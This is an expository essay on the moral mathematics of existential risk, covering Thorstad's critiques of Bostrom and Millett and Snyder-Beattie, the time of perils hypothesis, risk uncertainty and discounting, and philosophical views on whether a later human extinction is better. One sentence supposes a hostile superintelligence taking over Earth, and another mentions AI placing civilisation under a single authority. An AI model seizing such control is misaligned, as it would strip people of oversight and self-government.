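If future people count as well as those alive today, preventing extinction this century can look far more important than anything else people might do, because it also saves the later centuries that humanity would go on to survive. But if a similar risk returns every century, preventing extinction in this one probably just postpones it and saves fewer later centuries. This is the best reason to think that near-certain extinction in the long run should affect decisions now.

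Ord described a simple model of this in *The Precipice*, which the philosopher David Thorstad developed in *High risk, low reward* (2023). Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*, and that the risk of extinction is *r* in each one. Adding up the value of each century, weighted by the chance of surviving it, gives

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

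At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and has no effect on later risks. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for whatever follows, which comes to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

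*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The value of halving this century's extinction risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. When risk is high in every century, halving this century's risk is more likely to prevent extinction, but the future it saves is expected to be shorter, and the two effects offset each other exactly. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and eliminating it is worth one century.

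In this model, reducing the risk by a given number of percentage points is worth more when the risk starts lower, even though people who think the risk is low usually treat that as a reason not to work on it. A reduction of a tenth of a point is worth 0.005 centuries if the risk starts at 20% and 0.5 centuries if it starts at 0.2%.

One century is still worth a lot. If 10 billion people live in it, cutting the risk by 1% of its present level is worth as much as 100 million lives. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, enough to outweigh every other way of helping people. A project that cut the risk by a trillionth of its present level would be worth a hundredth of one life, so helping several people out of poverty might well do more good.

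Extinction is equally certain in the long run whether the risk is 20% or 0.1% per century, but in the model the future is worth about 250 times more at the lower risk, because its value depends on how soon extinction is likely to come. The model also assumes that an extra century is always worth having, which is false on some moral views.

### Growth and lasting reductions

Later centuries may be worth more than this one if more people live in them, or live better. Thorstad worked out what a 10% cut in this century's risk would then be worth, in units of the present century:

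| How the value of a century grows | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Growth raises every figure except those in the first row, but far more where the risk is low. The last row would fit a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions at a constant speed, since its volume grows with the cube of time. Thorstad doubts that such growth will happen soon enough to help, because most demographers expect the world's population to peak this century and then fall. He cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, even if no catastrophe kills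 everyone.

Longer-lasting safety measures help less than one might expect. Eliminating the risk for the next *N* centuries is worth just *N* centuries. If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth only five-ninths of a century, but permanently cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

### Bostrom's hundred million lives

The best-known claim of astronomical value is from a 2013 paper by Bostrom. He imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which amounts to about 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. He argued that lowering existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is therefore worth at least a hundred million lives. He regarded this estimate as conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

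Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that Bostrom's sum requires a change in cumulative risk. Multiplying 10¹⁶ by 10⁻⁸ makes sense only if the chance of surviving the whole billion years rises by 10⁻⁸. A billion years is ten million centuries, so at a constant risk *r* per century, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − *r*)^10,000,000. This exceeds 10⁻⁸ only if *r* is below about 1.84 in a million. (The working paper and Thorstad's blog version, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, both print 1.6 in a million, but the formula gives 1.84.) Many people who study the subject put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. On Thorstad's reading, Bostrom's tiny reduction in cumulative risk therefore requires cutting the risk per century roughly 100,000-fold and keeping it that low for a billion years.

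Reducing this century's risk alone by 10⁻⁸ saves far fewer lives in expectation. With a billion people and a constant risk of 20% per century, the expected number of future lives falls from 10¹⁶ to about 4 billion. The reduction is then worth about 50 lives, or about 1,000 if the constant risk is 1%.

In the forum discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord replied that surviving a billion years does require a yearly risk of roughly one in a billion, but that the case for reducing risk this century only needs some chance that the risk will fall that far for reasons other than that work. He thinks a chance of one in a million would be enough for Bostrom's argument and that the real chance is much higher. His example is the nautilus, whose lineage has lasted about 500 million years.

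Ord is right that the action itself must achieve Thorstad's 100,000-fold reduction only if the risk would otherwise stay high. But a one-in-a-million chance of a safe future is far too small to support Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives, since 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁸ is 100. To reach that figure, the safe future has to be likely or contain vastly more than a billion people at a time. The nautilus is also an odd guide to human survival, because its group has outlasted many of the species in it, as the genus *Homo* did, and nautiluses can't build weapons.

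The two also disagree about whether Bostrom made a mistake. In the blog version, Thorstad calls Bostrom's estimate "worse than false" because it makes an enormous change sound small. Ord thinks Thorstad found no mathematical error and only made a different assumption about how risk will change. This seems fair, but the different assumption changes the answer by a factor of two million.

### Background risk and the price of biosecurity

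Thorstad's second complaint is that people who estimate the value of reducing one danger often ignore *background risk*, the risk from all the others. His main example is a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who estimated the cost of saving a year of life by preventing biological catastrophes. They imagined a $250 billion programme that cuts the biological risk by 1% of its present level. They assumed that, without such a catastrophe, Earth would have a population of 10 billion for the next million years, for a total of 10¹⁶ life-years. But humanity could escape an engineered plague and still die out in a nuclear war long before the million years had passed.

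Let *b* be the biological risk per century and *r* the total risk per century, including *b*. If the programme lowers biological risk in every future century, it adds about 10¹² × 0.01*b*/*r*² life-years, where 10¹² is the number of life-years in one century. If it lowers the risk only in this century, it adds 10¹² × 0.01*b*/*r*. Dividing $250 billion by either quantity gives the cost per life-year in that case. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had three estimates of *b*.

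| Biological risk per century | Original cost per life-year | *r* = 20%, all centuries | *r* = 1%, all centuries | *r* = 20%, this century | *r* = 1%, this century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13–0.50 | $50–200 | $0.25–0.50 | $250–1,000 | $25–50 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $30–1,500 | $60,000–3.1 million | $3,000–150,000 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $18–50 | $35,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |

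In the first row, Thorstad prints $5.00 instead of $0.50 in the first range and $13 instead of $25 in the last, but his stated inputs give the figures above. Where the total risk is 1%, the biological part can be at most 1%.

When the programme works in every century, a total risk of 1% per century leaves the original costs almost unchanged, but only because 1/*r*² is then 10,000, which happens to be the number of centuries in a million years. At 20%, it costs 400 times as much per life-year.

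Whether biosecurity still looks worthwhile depends on the alternative. Many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars to save a year of life, and by that standard biosecurity is still good value under several of the revised estimates. Thorstad compares it with the best global health charities, which the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates can save a life for several thousand dollars, or roughly $100 per life-year. If the programme works only in this century, it costs less than that per life-year in just one case, which combines the highest estimates of biological risk with a total risk of 1%. The result also depends heavily on biological risk itself, and the table's estimates of *b* differ by a factor of more than 12,000, so better evidence about pathogens could matter more than settling the argument about background risk.

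In a footnote, Thorstad also objects that Millett and Snyder-Beattie multiply separate estimates of the risk and of the number of future life-years. The two are linked, because a riskier future is usually a shorter one. Ord found this more interesting than the main criticism. The criticism about background risk did not persuade him, since a million years is about how long a typical species lasts. Even a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would make a million years an underestimate of humanity's expected future. He thought it more contentious to assume that risk will stay high. Another commenter asked him why, and called this central to the disagreement.

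### Whether the danger will pass

The time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that technology has made humanity able to destroy itself, but that a long and safe future may follow if people learn to control it within a few centuries. If this is right, reducing the risk now would be extremely valuable, because it would improve humanity's chance of reaching safety.

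Suppose the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries, including this one, and then falls to a low level for good. Let *V* be the value of the safe future that follows. To get there, humanity must survive this century and then the remaining *N* − 1 dangerous ones, so cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds

*fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *V*,

plus a small amount, less than *fv*, for the dangerous centuries themselves. The table from *High risk, low reward* gives the value of a 10% cut if the risk is 20% per century until the danger passes, again in present centuries:

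| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

If no safe period followed, the same cut would be worth 0.1. The hypothesis can therefore raise the value more than a thousandfold, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, and can then expect a long life, with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first person should do almost anything to survive the weekend, while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might do better to enjoy the time left.

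The danger might pass if humanity becomes wiser or more united. Sagan hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power. Bostrom has suggested that an optimist could expect people's reasoning to improve over the century, and Ord that humanity as a whole could acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that none of them explains how such changes would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. He tries to estimate the effect of unity. If a country with 5% of the world's population started to care about everyone instead of only its own citizens, it would have twenty times as many people to protect. For India and China, which each have more than 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold. On his reckoning, extinction would therefore matter at most about twenty times as much to a large country, which is well short of what the hypothesis requires.

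Thorstad considers the economic argument, that richer societies spend more on safety, one of the best, but he doubts that it covers the right risks. In Aschenbrenner's original model, consumption causes the danger, as it does with climate change, while people who think existential risk is high mostly worry about new technology. Safety research can also create dangers. A technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, and Thorstad cites Ord's view that research into it might do more harm than good. Countries also have an incentive to leave the spending to others, because everyone benefits from a lower extinction risk, whoever pays for it.

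Space settlement would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but by Ord's estimates natural hazards account for very little of this century's risk. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a hostile superintelligence could take over Earth and then fail to reach a few colonists on Mars. Settlements around distant stars would be safer, since even light takes years to travel between them, but they probably won't exist for many millennia. If the risk stayed at 20% per century until then, humanity would almost certainly go extinct first.

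Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI might end the danger by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every risk. Many supporters of the hypothesis would regard this as the most important case, so omitting it limits what he can conclude. Such an authority would bring other dangers, including permanent tyranny.

The belief that new technology has made this century dangerous is also in tension with the belief that later centuries will be safe. Later technology will probably be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Thorstad concludes that the arguments for a time of perils are inconclusive, which seems right for anyone who needs the hypothesis to be probable.

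Even if the risk falls, people have to keep it low. Thorstad calculates that if one generation runs a 10% risk, about 100,000 generations would have to run none to bring the average down to one in a million. Ord, who praised this part of the paper, proposes a constitution for humanity that gives each generation a shrinking share of a fixed total budget of existential risk. Indefinite survival would then be possible because the risks would add up to a finite total, but no generation could punish an earlier one for exceeding its share.

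### When nobody knows the risk

The other main reply to Thorstad starts from the fact that nobody knows what the risk per century is or will be. Suppose it is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01%, and stays the same in every century. Humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years is 0.003% in the first case and 99% in the second, which averages to 49.5%. Averaging the two risks first gives about 5% per century and a survival chance of only 0.6%, which is about 80 times too low.

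The difference comes from whether we average the risks before or after calculating the value of the future. The future is worth 9 centuries if the risk is 10% and 9,999 if it is 0.01%, for an average of 5,004. If we average the two risks first and treat the result as constant, the future is worth only 19 centuries. Survival probabilities fall so quickly as the risk rises that nearly all of the chance of surviving a long period comes from the low-risk possibility.

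Anybody still alive after a thousand years would have reason to think the lower figure was correct. The probability that the risk was 10% would have dropped from 50% to about 26%, and the estimated risk for the next century from 5% to 2.6%. After 5,000 years the estimate would be 0.06%, although the true risk had never changed. This is an example of the Lindy effect, in which the longer something has lasted, the longer it can be expected to last. Ord notes that the effect can be a feature of people's estimates rather than of the thing itself, so it can hold even for things that are becoming less robust.

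Lifetimes of this kind have a *fat tail*, meaning that very long durations are unlikely but not negligible. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) uses such a distribution to estimate how long the detectable technology of alien civilisations might last. For humanity, suppose that every risk between 0 and 20% per century is equally likely. If the risk is *r*, the expected length of the future is 1/*r* centuries, counting the last one. The risk has a 90% chance of being between 2% and 20%, and this range adds about 11.5 centuries to the average. The range from 0.2% to 2% has only a 9% chance but adds another 11.5 centuries, as does the range from 0.02% to 0.2%, which has a 0.9% chance. Each further range, ten times lower than the last, adds the same amount, so the expected length of the future is infinite, as it is under Gott's rule.

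None of this shows that reducing the risk today is more valuable. If the risk is the same in every century, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv* whether that risk is 10% or 0.01%, so it is also worth *fv* to someone who doesn't know which figure is right. Uncertainty raises this value only if the present risk might be high while the later risk is low, or if an action removes a similar number of percentage points at both risk levels.

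Suppose the extinction risk is 10% this century, and is equally likely afterwards to stay at 10% per century or to fall permanently to 0.01%. Cutting this century's risk to 9% is then worth about 50 centuries, compared with 0.1 if the risk were certain to stay at 10%. If the chance that risk falls is only 10%, the cut is worth about 10 centuries, and if that chance is 1%, about 1.1. Even someone who thinks the time of perils is improbable may therefore find that it accounts for most of the expected value of reducing risk now.

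The value of reducing risk now depends on how likely later risk is to be low if the present danger is real. If a 10% risk this century shows that humanity is generally bad at handling powerful technology, later risk is likely to be high too. Much of the disagreement between Ord and Thorstad seems to be about how strongly present and later risk are connected.

### Events that cancel the benefit

The philosopher Christian Tarsney has a model that puts this uncertainty into a single number. If people prevent extinction today but an unrelated disaster kills everyone in 5,000 years, whatever they achieved ends then. Tarsney uses the term *exogenous nullifying event* for anything that wipes out the difference an action made. Such an event need not be a disaster: if humanity had died out but another intelligent species had later evolved and done just as well, that would eventually cancel the difference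 too.

As Thorstad describes it, the model compares two ways of spending a million dollars. One produces 10,000 years of healthy life for people now. The other very slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. If humanity survives that long, it settles the stars at a tenth of the speed of light until it goes extinct or the universe is no longer habitable, and each star it reaches is worth 5% as much as Earth. The second option is better in expectation if the yearly chance of a nullifying event is below 0.0135%, or about 1.3% per century.

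Thorstad thinks settlement would be much slower, because people who reach an empty planet have little reason to leave until it fills up. If they spend a thousand years on each planet and the next star is five light years away, they spread at 0.5% of the speed of light. At that speed, the second option is better only if the yearly chance of a nullifying event is below 0.00145%, or about 0.15% per century.

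In Tarsney's version, the value of the star settlements varies roughly with the inverse fourth power of the yearly risk, *r*. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, and adding up that growth over a lifetime that averages 1/*r* years gives the fourth power. If the risk is ten times lower, the settlements are worth about 10,000 times more. A 1% chance that the risk is ten times lower than expected therefore contributes about a hundred times as much to the expected value as the other 99%. Uncertainty about the risk raises the expected value of the long-term option, even for people who think it probably doesn't meet the threshold.

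### Small chances of vast futures

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) gives the boldest version of the reply in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. The blogger supposes that there is only a 10% chance that humanity could ever bring extinction risk close to zero, and only a 10% chance that people who avert one disaster will avoid the others until then. Together these make reducing the risk a hundred times less valuable. The blogger then gives an estimate of 10⁵² possible future lives a 0.01% chance of being right, which leaves 10⁴⁸ expected lives. Dividing by a hundred still leaves 10⁴⁶, so the conclusion barely changes. The blogger says Thorstad's argument works only if the probability of a future falls in proportion to its value, and that anyone with the slightest doubt about this should expect vast stakes.

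The arithmetic is correct, but many people find it suspicious that it works equally well for almost any figure. Bentham's Bulldog discusses the St Petersburg paradox, a game in which a coin is tossed until it lands tails. The player wins 2 units if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. The chance halves each time the prize doubles, so every possible toss adds 1 to the expected value, which is infinite. Yet the chance of winning more than 8 units is only 1 in 8, and hardly anyone would give up all they own to play. The even spread of risks between 0 and 20% has the same structure, because ever less likely cases contribute equally to the expected value.

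Philosophers use the term *fanaticism* for the view that a tiny chance of enough value is better than any certain but modest good. Ord himself thinks the usual estimates of the value of humanity's future may be about right as averages but depend heavily on very unlikely futures of extreme value. He suggests that a better criticism than Thorstad's would ask whether expected value is the right guide in such cases. If any possible future has infinite value, expected value can't rank choices at all. A commenter under *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* points out that every choice leaves some chance of reaching that future, so every choice has infinite expected value.

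The objection is more serious when the probability of a safe future is lower. Someone who puts that probability at 10% isn't relying on a remote possibility, and has reason to value reducing the risk without any figure like 10⁵². The objection applies much more to someone who puts it at one in a trillion and still ranks reducing the risk above everything else because the future might be a quadrillion times larger. Bentham's Bulldog makes both kinds of argument, and the first is far more convincing. Another commenter observed that the case began with dangerous technology and a large future, but now also needs a technology that can reduce all other risks to almost nothing. People who doubt that such a technology is possible have less reason to accept the conclusion.

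### Extinction as a discount rate

Economists usually reduce the value of future benefits by a fixed percentage a year, called the discount rate. Part of it can reflect *pure time preference*, the view that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later. Many philosophers reject this view because it makes people count for less for being born later. The Stern Review, Nicholas Stern's report for the British government on the economics of climate change, also rejected it, but still discounted by 0.1% a year because future people might not exist to receive the benefits.

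Stern's rate of 1 in 1,000 a year implies a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century and 63% within a millennium. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think natural risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year. Stern's rate is 87 times that limit, so it makes sense only if nearly all of the danger is technological.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk matters more over longer horizons. The last column below shows the results if the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.2% or 0.0001%, an average of almost exactly 0.1%.

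| Years until the benefit | Weight at a constant 0.1% a year | Weight if the rate is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 56.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 49.5% |

Stern's constant rate is a good approximation for decisions about the next hundred years. But if the rate is uncertain in this way, using a constant one gives a benefit 10,000 years away about 1/11,000 of the weight it should have. Anyone who applies it to questions such as nuclear waste storage is in effect claiming to know that risk will never fall.

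Thorstad sees a use for extinction-based discounting in the debate over *longtermism*, the view that the best thing people can do now is usually whatever most benefits the far future. Critics of longtermism sometimes appeal to pure time preference. If the risk is 20% per century, they don't need that appeal, because there is only an 11% chance that anyone will be alive in a thousand years to benefit. But they would have to accept that this century is extremely dangerous and that later ones will be no safer.

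A fixed rate is also unsuitable for judging efforts to prevent extinction, because those efforts change the rate. If a policy permanently halved a yearly risk of 0.1%, humanity's expected future would double from about 1,000 years to 2,000. An analyst who kept discounting at 0.1% would record no gain.

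## Whether it matters that extinction comes later rather than sooner

Calculations of the loss from an early extinction assume that later centuries are worth having. If those centuries add nothing to the value of human history, it hardly matters how many of them a policy saves. The philosopher James Lenman (2002) questioned this assumption in *On becoming extinct*. He argued that humanity has to end at some time, and that it is hard to see why a later end would be better from an impersonal standpoint.

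### Lenman's argument

Someone who takes an impersonal standpoint looks at the whole of history at once and favours no generation over another. The argument can then be set out in four steps:

1. Humanity will go extinct whatever anyone does, so people can only affect the date.
2. Extinction is bad for the last people, because much of what they care about ends with them.
3. Some generation suffers this misfortune in every possible history, and it is no worse for one generation than for another.
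4. Human history has no goal that an early end would prevent it from reaching, and no proper length that it would fall short of.

In *A good exit*, Toby Handfield quotes Lenman's conclusion that the timing of these evils "makes no very obvious difference" from an impersonal standpoint. Lenman's claim is cautious, since a difference can exist without being obvious.

In the fourth step, Lenman replies to people who think humanity would be dying young. He points out that the present will look like the childhood of the species if humans last for countless millennia, but like its old age, at least to an imaginary alien, if they disappear tomorrow. "Childhood" here means only the early part of however long humanity turns out to last, so a species cannot die young in the way that a child can.

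Lenman compares the people alive near the end to a couple who had planned to have children and find that they cannot. People want successors who will think about them and value their work, and he regards this wish as a respectable part of an ethical life. But the wish belongs to a particular generation, and other considerations can outweigh it. For example, it would be wrong to create many people knowing that they would suffer, just so that we could have successors.

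The four steps don't quite establish the conclusion. Suppose humanity could last either ten more generations or 10,000. Both histories end with the same misfortune, but the longer one contains 9,990 more generations. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that adding those generations does not make history better. Much of the disagreement about whether the date of extinction matters is about this premise.

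### The parallel with individual death

Everybody dies, but almost everyone thinks dying at 20 is worse than dying at 80. The usual explanation is that death is bad because of what it takes away. Handfield adds that we must compare the person's life with another life that also ends in death. Someone who dies at 20 instead of 80 still loses 60 years. So when something happens can matter even if it is certain to happen.

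That refutes the crudest version of the argument, but it doesn't show that later extinction is better. Someone who dies at 20 instead of 80 loses 60 years they would have lived, but if humanity dies out this century, nobody is deprived of life in the year 5000, because the people who would have lived then never exist.

The parallel works best for people alive when extinction happens. If it killed 8 billion people who had an average of 40 years left, they would lose 320 billion years of life, whether humanity would otherwise have lasted another century or another million years.

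One way to defend the parallel is to treat the species itself as something whose life can go well or badly. Handfield looks for support by comparing Mozart, who died at 35, with Haydn, who lived to 77. Even if both lives contained the same amount of good, many people would prefer the longer one, which suggests that length has some value in itself for a person.

Handfield doubts that this applies to a species. He imagines one population about the size of New York that lasts a fairly short time, and another about the size of Swindon, an English town, that lasts far longer. The same number of people live in total, and their lives are equally good. For example, 8 million people for 1,000 years and 200,000 people for 40,000 years both add up to 8 billion years of life. Handfield sees no reason to prefer the second history, though he admits that it is hard to argue about such judgements without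 begging the question. Even if he is wrong, the example is useful because it separates how long humanity lasts from how many people get to live.

### Counting additional lives

On *total views*, every additional good life makes the world better, whoever lives it and whenever. Anyone who holds such a view rejects Lenman's fifth premise. At 130 million births a year, another century would add 13 billion people and another million years would add 130 trillion. If their lives were equally good, the second gain would be 10,000 times as large but of the same kind. The date of extinction matters only because it affects how many people live, so Handfield's two populations are equally good on total views.

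*Average views* rank histories by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. Suppose the 100 billion people born so far had lives worth 50 points on average, and all later lives would be worth 60. Another century would raise the average to about 51.2, and another million years would raise it to almost 60. The longer extension is then only eight or nine times as good as the shorter one, although it lasts 10,000 times as long. If later lives were worth 45 points, average views would imply that it is better for humanity to end sooner, even if those later people were glad to be alive.

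Total views have the well-known problem of implying the *repugnant conclusion*, that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Owen Clifton (2025), in an article summarised by Queen's University, raises a related problem. People think postponing extinction matters greatly if the future is utopian but not if it is dystopian, yet a dystopia could contain more total happiness. For example, a trillion lives with 1 point of happiness each contain twice as much as 10 billion lives with 50 points each. Clifton considers whether the value of rational activity would better explain this difference in attitude.

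This objection weakens the claim that a million extra years must be worth far more than a century, because it makes the value of those years depend on what they are like. It does not help Lenman much, since someone who thinks a utopia is worth waiting for already believes that the date can matter.

### Counting harm to people

On *person-affecting views*, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Finneron-Burns takes this approach to extinction, using the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism*, on which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The grounds for rejecting a principle must come from its effects on people, so someone who never exists has no complaint. The loss of future happy lives therefore doesn't make extinction wrong, but the pain, early deaths and distress of people who do exist can.

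Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, uses the term *equivalence views* for theories on which the badness of extinction lies entirely in how it happens. *Further-loss views* also count the loss of what would have come afterwards. On an equivalence view, killing everyone in 2500 would be as wrong as killing the same number of people in 2100, because people alive in 2500 would have the same complaint. Postponing a violent extinction from 2100 to 2500 would not make it less bad unless it led to fewer deaths or less suffering. If everyone freely chose not to have children and nobody minded, there might be nothing wrong with extinction at any date.

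Handfield warns against confusing how bad the process of extinction would be with how bad it would be for human history to be short. If humanity's end involved famine and war, people would have strong reasons to prevent them, but they would have the same reasons if the species were going to survive.

He nevertheless finds a person-affecting reason for delay that counts against Lenman's third step. Suppose humanity could end with either its tenth generation or its eleventh. The tenth is better off if there is an eleventh, because somebody carries on its work. The eleventh has the misfortune of being last, but it is not worse off, since it would otherwise not have existed. Postponing extinction therefore benefits one group and makes nobody worse off. The same reasoning applies when the eleventh generation has to choose.

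Handfield can accept Lenman's point that every history contains such a misfortune and still say that each threatened generation has a reason to postpone it. But the same reasoning seems to allow people to create a miserable generation for their own benefit, so it is hard to rely on person-affecting reasons alone when deciding how long humanity should last.

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Patrick Kaczmarek and Beard argue that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong earlier people who sacrificed their lives or livelihoods for posterity, because it would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. This is a reason not to cause extinction, but a weaker reason to prefer one date over another. Someone who died in a war so that their grandchildren could live in peace may have achieved nearly all of that aim within a century, and an unavoidable end in the distant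 future would not betray them.

### Projects that need later generations

Scheffler gives the interests of the last generation a much larger role. In P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, humans have become infertile and nobody has been born for more than 25 years. The people already alive need not die any earlier, but no one will follow them. Scheffler, as quoted in Boston Review, thinks the imminent disappearance of humanity would do far more than our own deaths to threaten our ability to treat other things as mattering. If he is right, much of what makes present lives worthwhile depends on people who have not been born.

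Handfield turns the idea into a simple model. The wellbeing of generation *i*, in a history of *n* generations, is

*wᵢ*(*n*) = *pᵢ* + *sᵢ*(*n*),

where *pᵢ* stands for the goods that the generation produces and enjoys itself, and *sᵢ*(*n*) for the goods it gets from later generations that continue its projects. A longer future raises only the second term. How much it matters whether that future lasts a century or a million years depends on how quickly the contribution of later generations fades.

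The table uses two invented rates to show how large the effect can be. It gives the share of the greatest possible benefit that the present generation would receive, assuming four generations per century.

| Further time humanity lasts | Each generation contributes half as much as the one before | Each generation contributes 1% less than the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 94% | 4% |
| 1,000 years | Almost 100% | 33% |
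| 10,000 years | Almost 100% | 98% |
| 1 million years | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The faster rate probably suits projects such as curing a disease or raising money for a school, where most of the benefit comes fairly soon. The slower one might suit someone who cares about the future of mathematics. At either rate, the present generation gains almost nothing if humanity lasts a million years rather than 10,000. Scheffler's argument is therefore a much better reason to prevent extinction in the next few centuries than to plan for the next million years. The later date could still have value, because people in the distant future will have their own reasons to want successors.

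Handfield notes that Scheffler has sometimes hinted at a stronger claim, that our projects lose their value unless an infinite number of descendants carry them on. If so, certain extinction would already deprive our projects of value, and postponing it by any finite time would not help. Mark Johnston asked in Boston Review whether life is a Ponzi scheme. The worry makes sense if each generation's life has value only because the next one's does, since the last generation's life would then have no value, and neither would any earlier generation's. Handfield avoids the problem by requiring only that projects continue for a substantial but finite time, which seems closer to what people want from them.

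Brooke Alan Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, accepts Lenman's view of the impersonal standpoint but thinks that even the living have less at stake than Lenman or Scheffler suggests. Most people achieve many of their goals within their lifetimes, such as marrying, travelling, having a career and enjoying the company of friends. Trisel argues that someone who hopes to influence readers for thousands of years has chosen an unrealistic goal and should be no more distressed at failing than at being unable to jump to the moon. If everyone stopped having children now, the last people would die within about 110 to 120 years, and he thinks that life in the meantime need not be empty.

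This is persuasive about projects that require thousands of years, but many smaller projects need only a few decades after the death of the person who started them. Trisel's argument also shows only that the last people would still have things worth doing, not that they would cope well with being the last.

### The value of humanity itself

In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick looks for a reason for humanity to continue that does not depend on maximising the number of happy lives. Many people share the *intuition of neutrality*, that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. Frick explores the idea that humanity has *final value*, or value for its own sake, and that the appropriate response to this value is to try to sustain humanity.

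He also discusses John Broome's objection that neutrality is "greedy". Suppose a catastrophe kills 8 billion people and prevents trillions of births. The deaths are clearly bad, but if the missing births are neutral in a strong enough sense, they may cancel out that badness, so that the outcome as a whole no longer counts as worse. Anyone who rejects total views by treating new lives as neutral needs to answer this objection.

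If Frick's proposal is right, people still have a reason to delay extinction even though it is inevitable, just as they look after a painting that will crumble one day. Each generation would have a reason to make sure there is another, without having to make the population as large as possible.

It is less clear how much more a million years would be worth than a century. Handfield discusses a related attitude, which the philosopher G. A. Cohen called conservatism, that favours keeping particular valuable things that already exist, even when something better could replace them. The reason to keep such a thing does not depend on how much longer it will last. If valuing humanity is like this, people have as strong a reason not to destroy it when it has a century left as when it has a million years. The million years matter far more if more time is itself better, but that requires preferring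 the longer-lasting of Handfield's two populations.

Adding the value of humanity to the value of people's welfare also creates conflicts between the two. Suppose the choice is between 10 billion very happy people over the next 1,000 years and 10 billion moderately happy people over 100,000 years. A defender of humanity's separate value has to say how much happiness the extra 99,000 years are worth, and it is hard to see what would justify any particular answer. Counting only welfare avoids this problem but brings back the difficulties of total views.

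The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggested that extinction soon would be unfortunate because humanity would leave important business unfinished. *Unfinished Business* develops this idea as an alternative to counting lost welfare. The idea conflicts with Lenman's claim that history has no goal, although the goal need not be a grand one that everybody shares. If the business were understanding the laws of physics, for example, the century in which people completed it could be worth more than the million years after it, so a short extension can differ in kind from a very long one and be more valuable.

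Handfield considers a similar view, that what matters is the highest level humanity ever achieves. He thinks this view gives people a reason to continue only while they might still improve on their best work. The philosopher Thomas Hurka goes further, citing Muhammad Ali, whose boxing career many people think would have been better without his last, weaker fights. On this reasoning, a long decline might make human history worse.

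Handfield also does not think that art gives people much reason to care about what happens after they are gone. He imagines a meteorite that will kill everyone and destroy every work of art. In a second version, the contents of the Uffizi Gallery in Florence survive for some years afterwards, but one person gets a painful kick in the shins. He finds it very hard to believe that paintings nobody will see are worth even that kick. This does not necessarily undermine Finneron-Burns's suggestion about helping art and science to outlast humans, which assumed that machines could carry them on.

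### When a later end would be worse

On some views, the sooner humanity ends, the better. Andreas Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, quotes David Benatar's claim that it would be better if there were no more people, or any conscious life. Others reach a similar conclusion because of what humans do to animals. For Benatar, an extra million years of human existence would be far worse than an extra century, so he would reject Lenman's indifference about the date as firmly as a total utilitarian would.

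Handfield argues that even people who are optimistic about most human lives should eventually want extinction to come sooner. He assumes only that it is better for a population to exist if everyone in it would live well enough, and better for it not to exist if everyone's life would be wretched enough. As the stars go out, all further lives would eventually be wretched, and each new generation would then make things worse.

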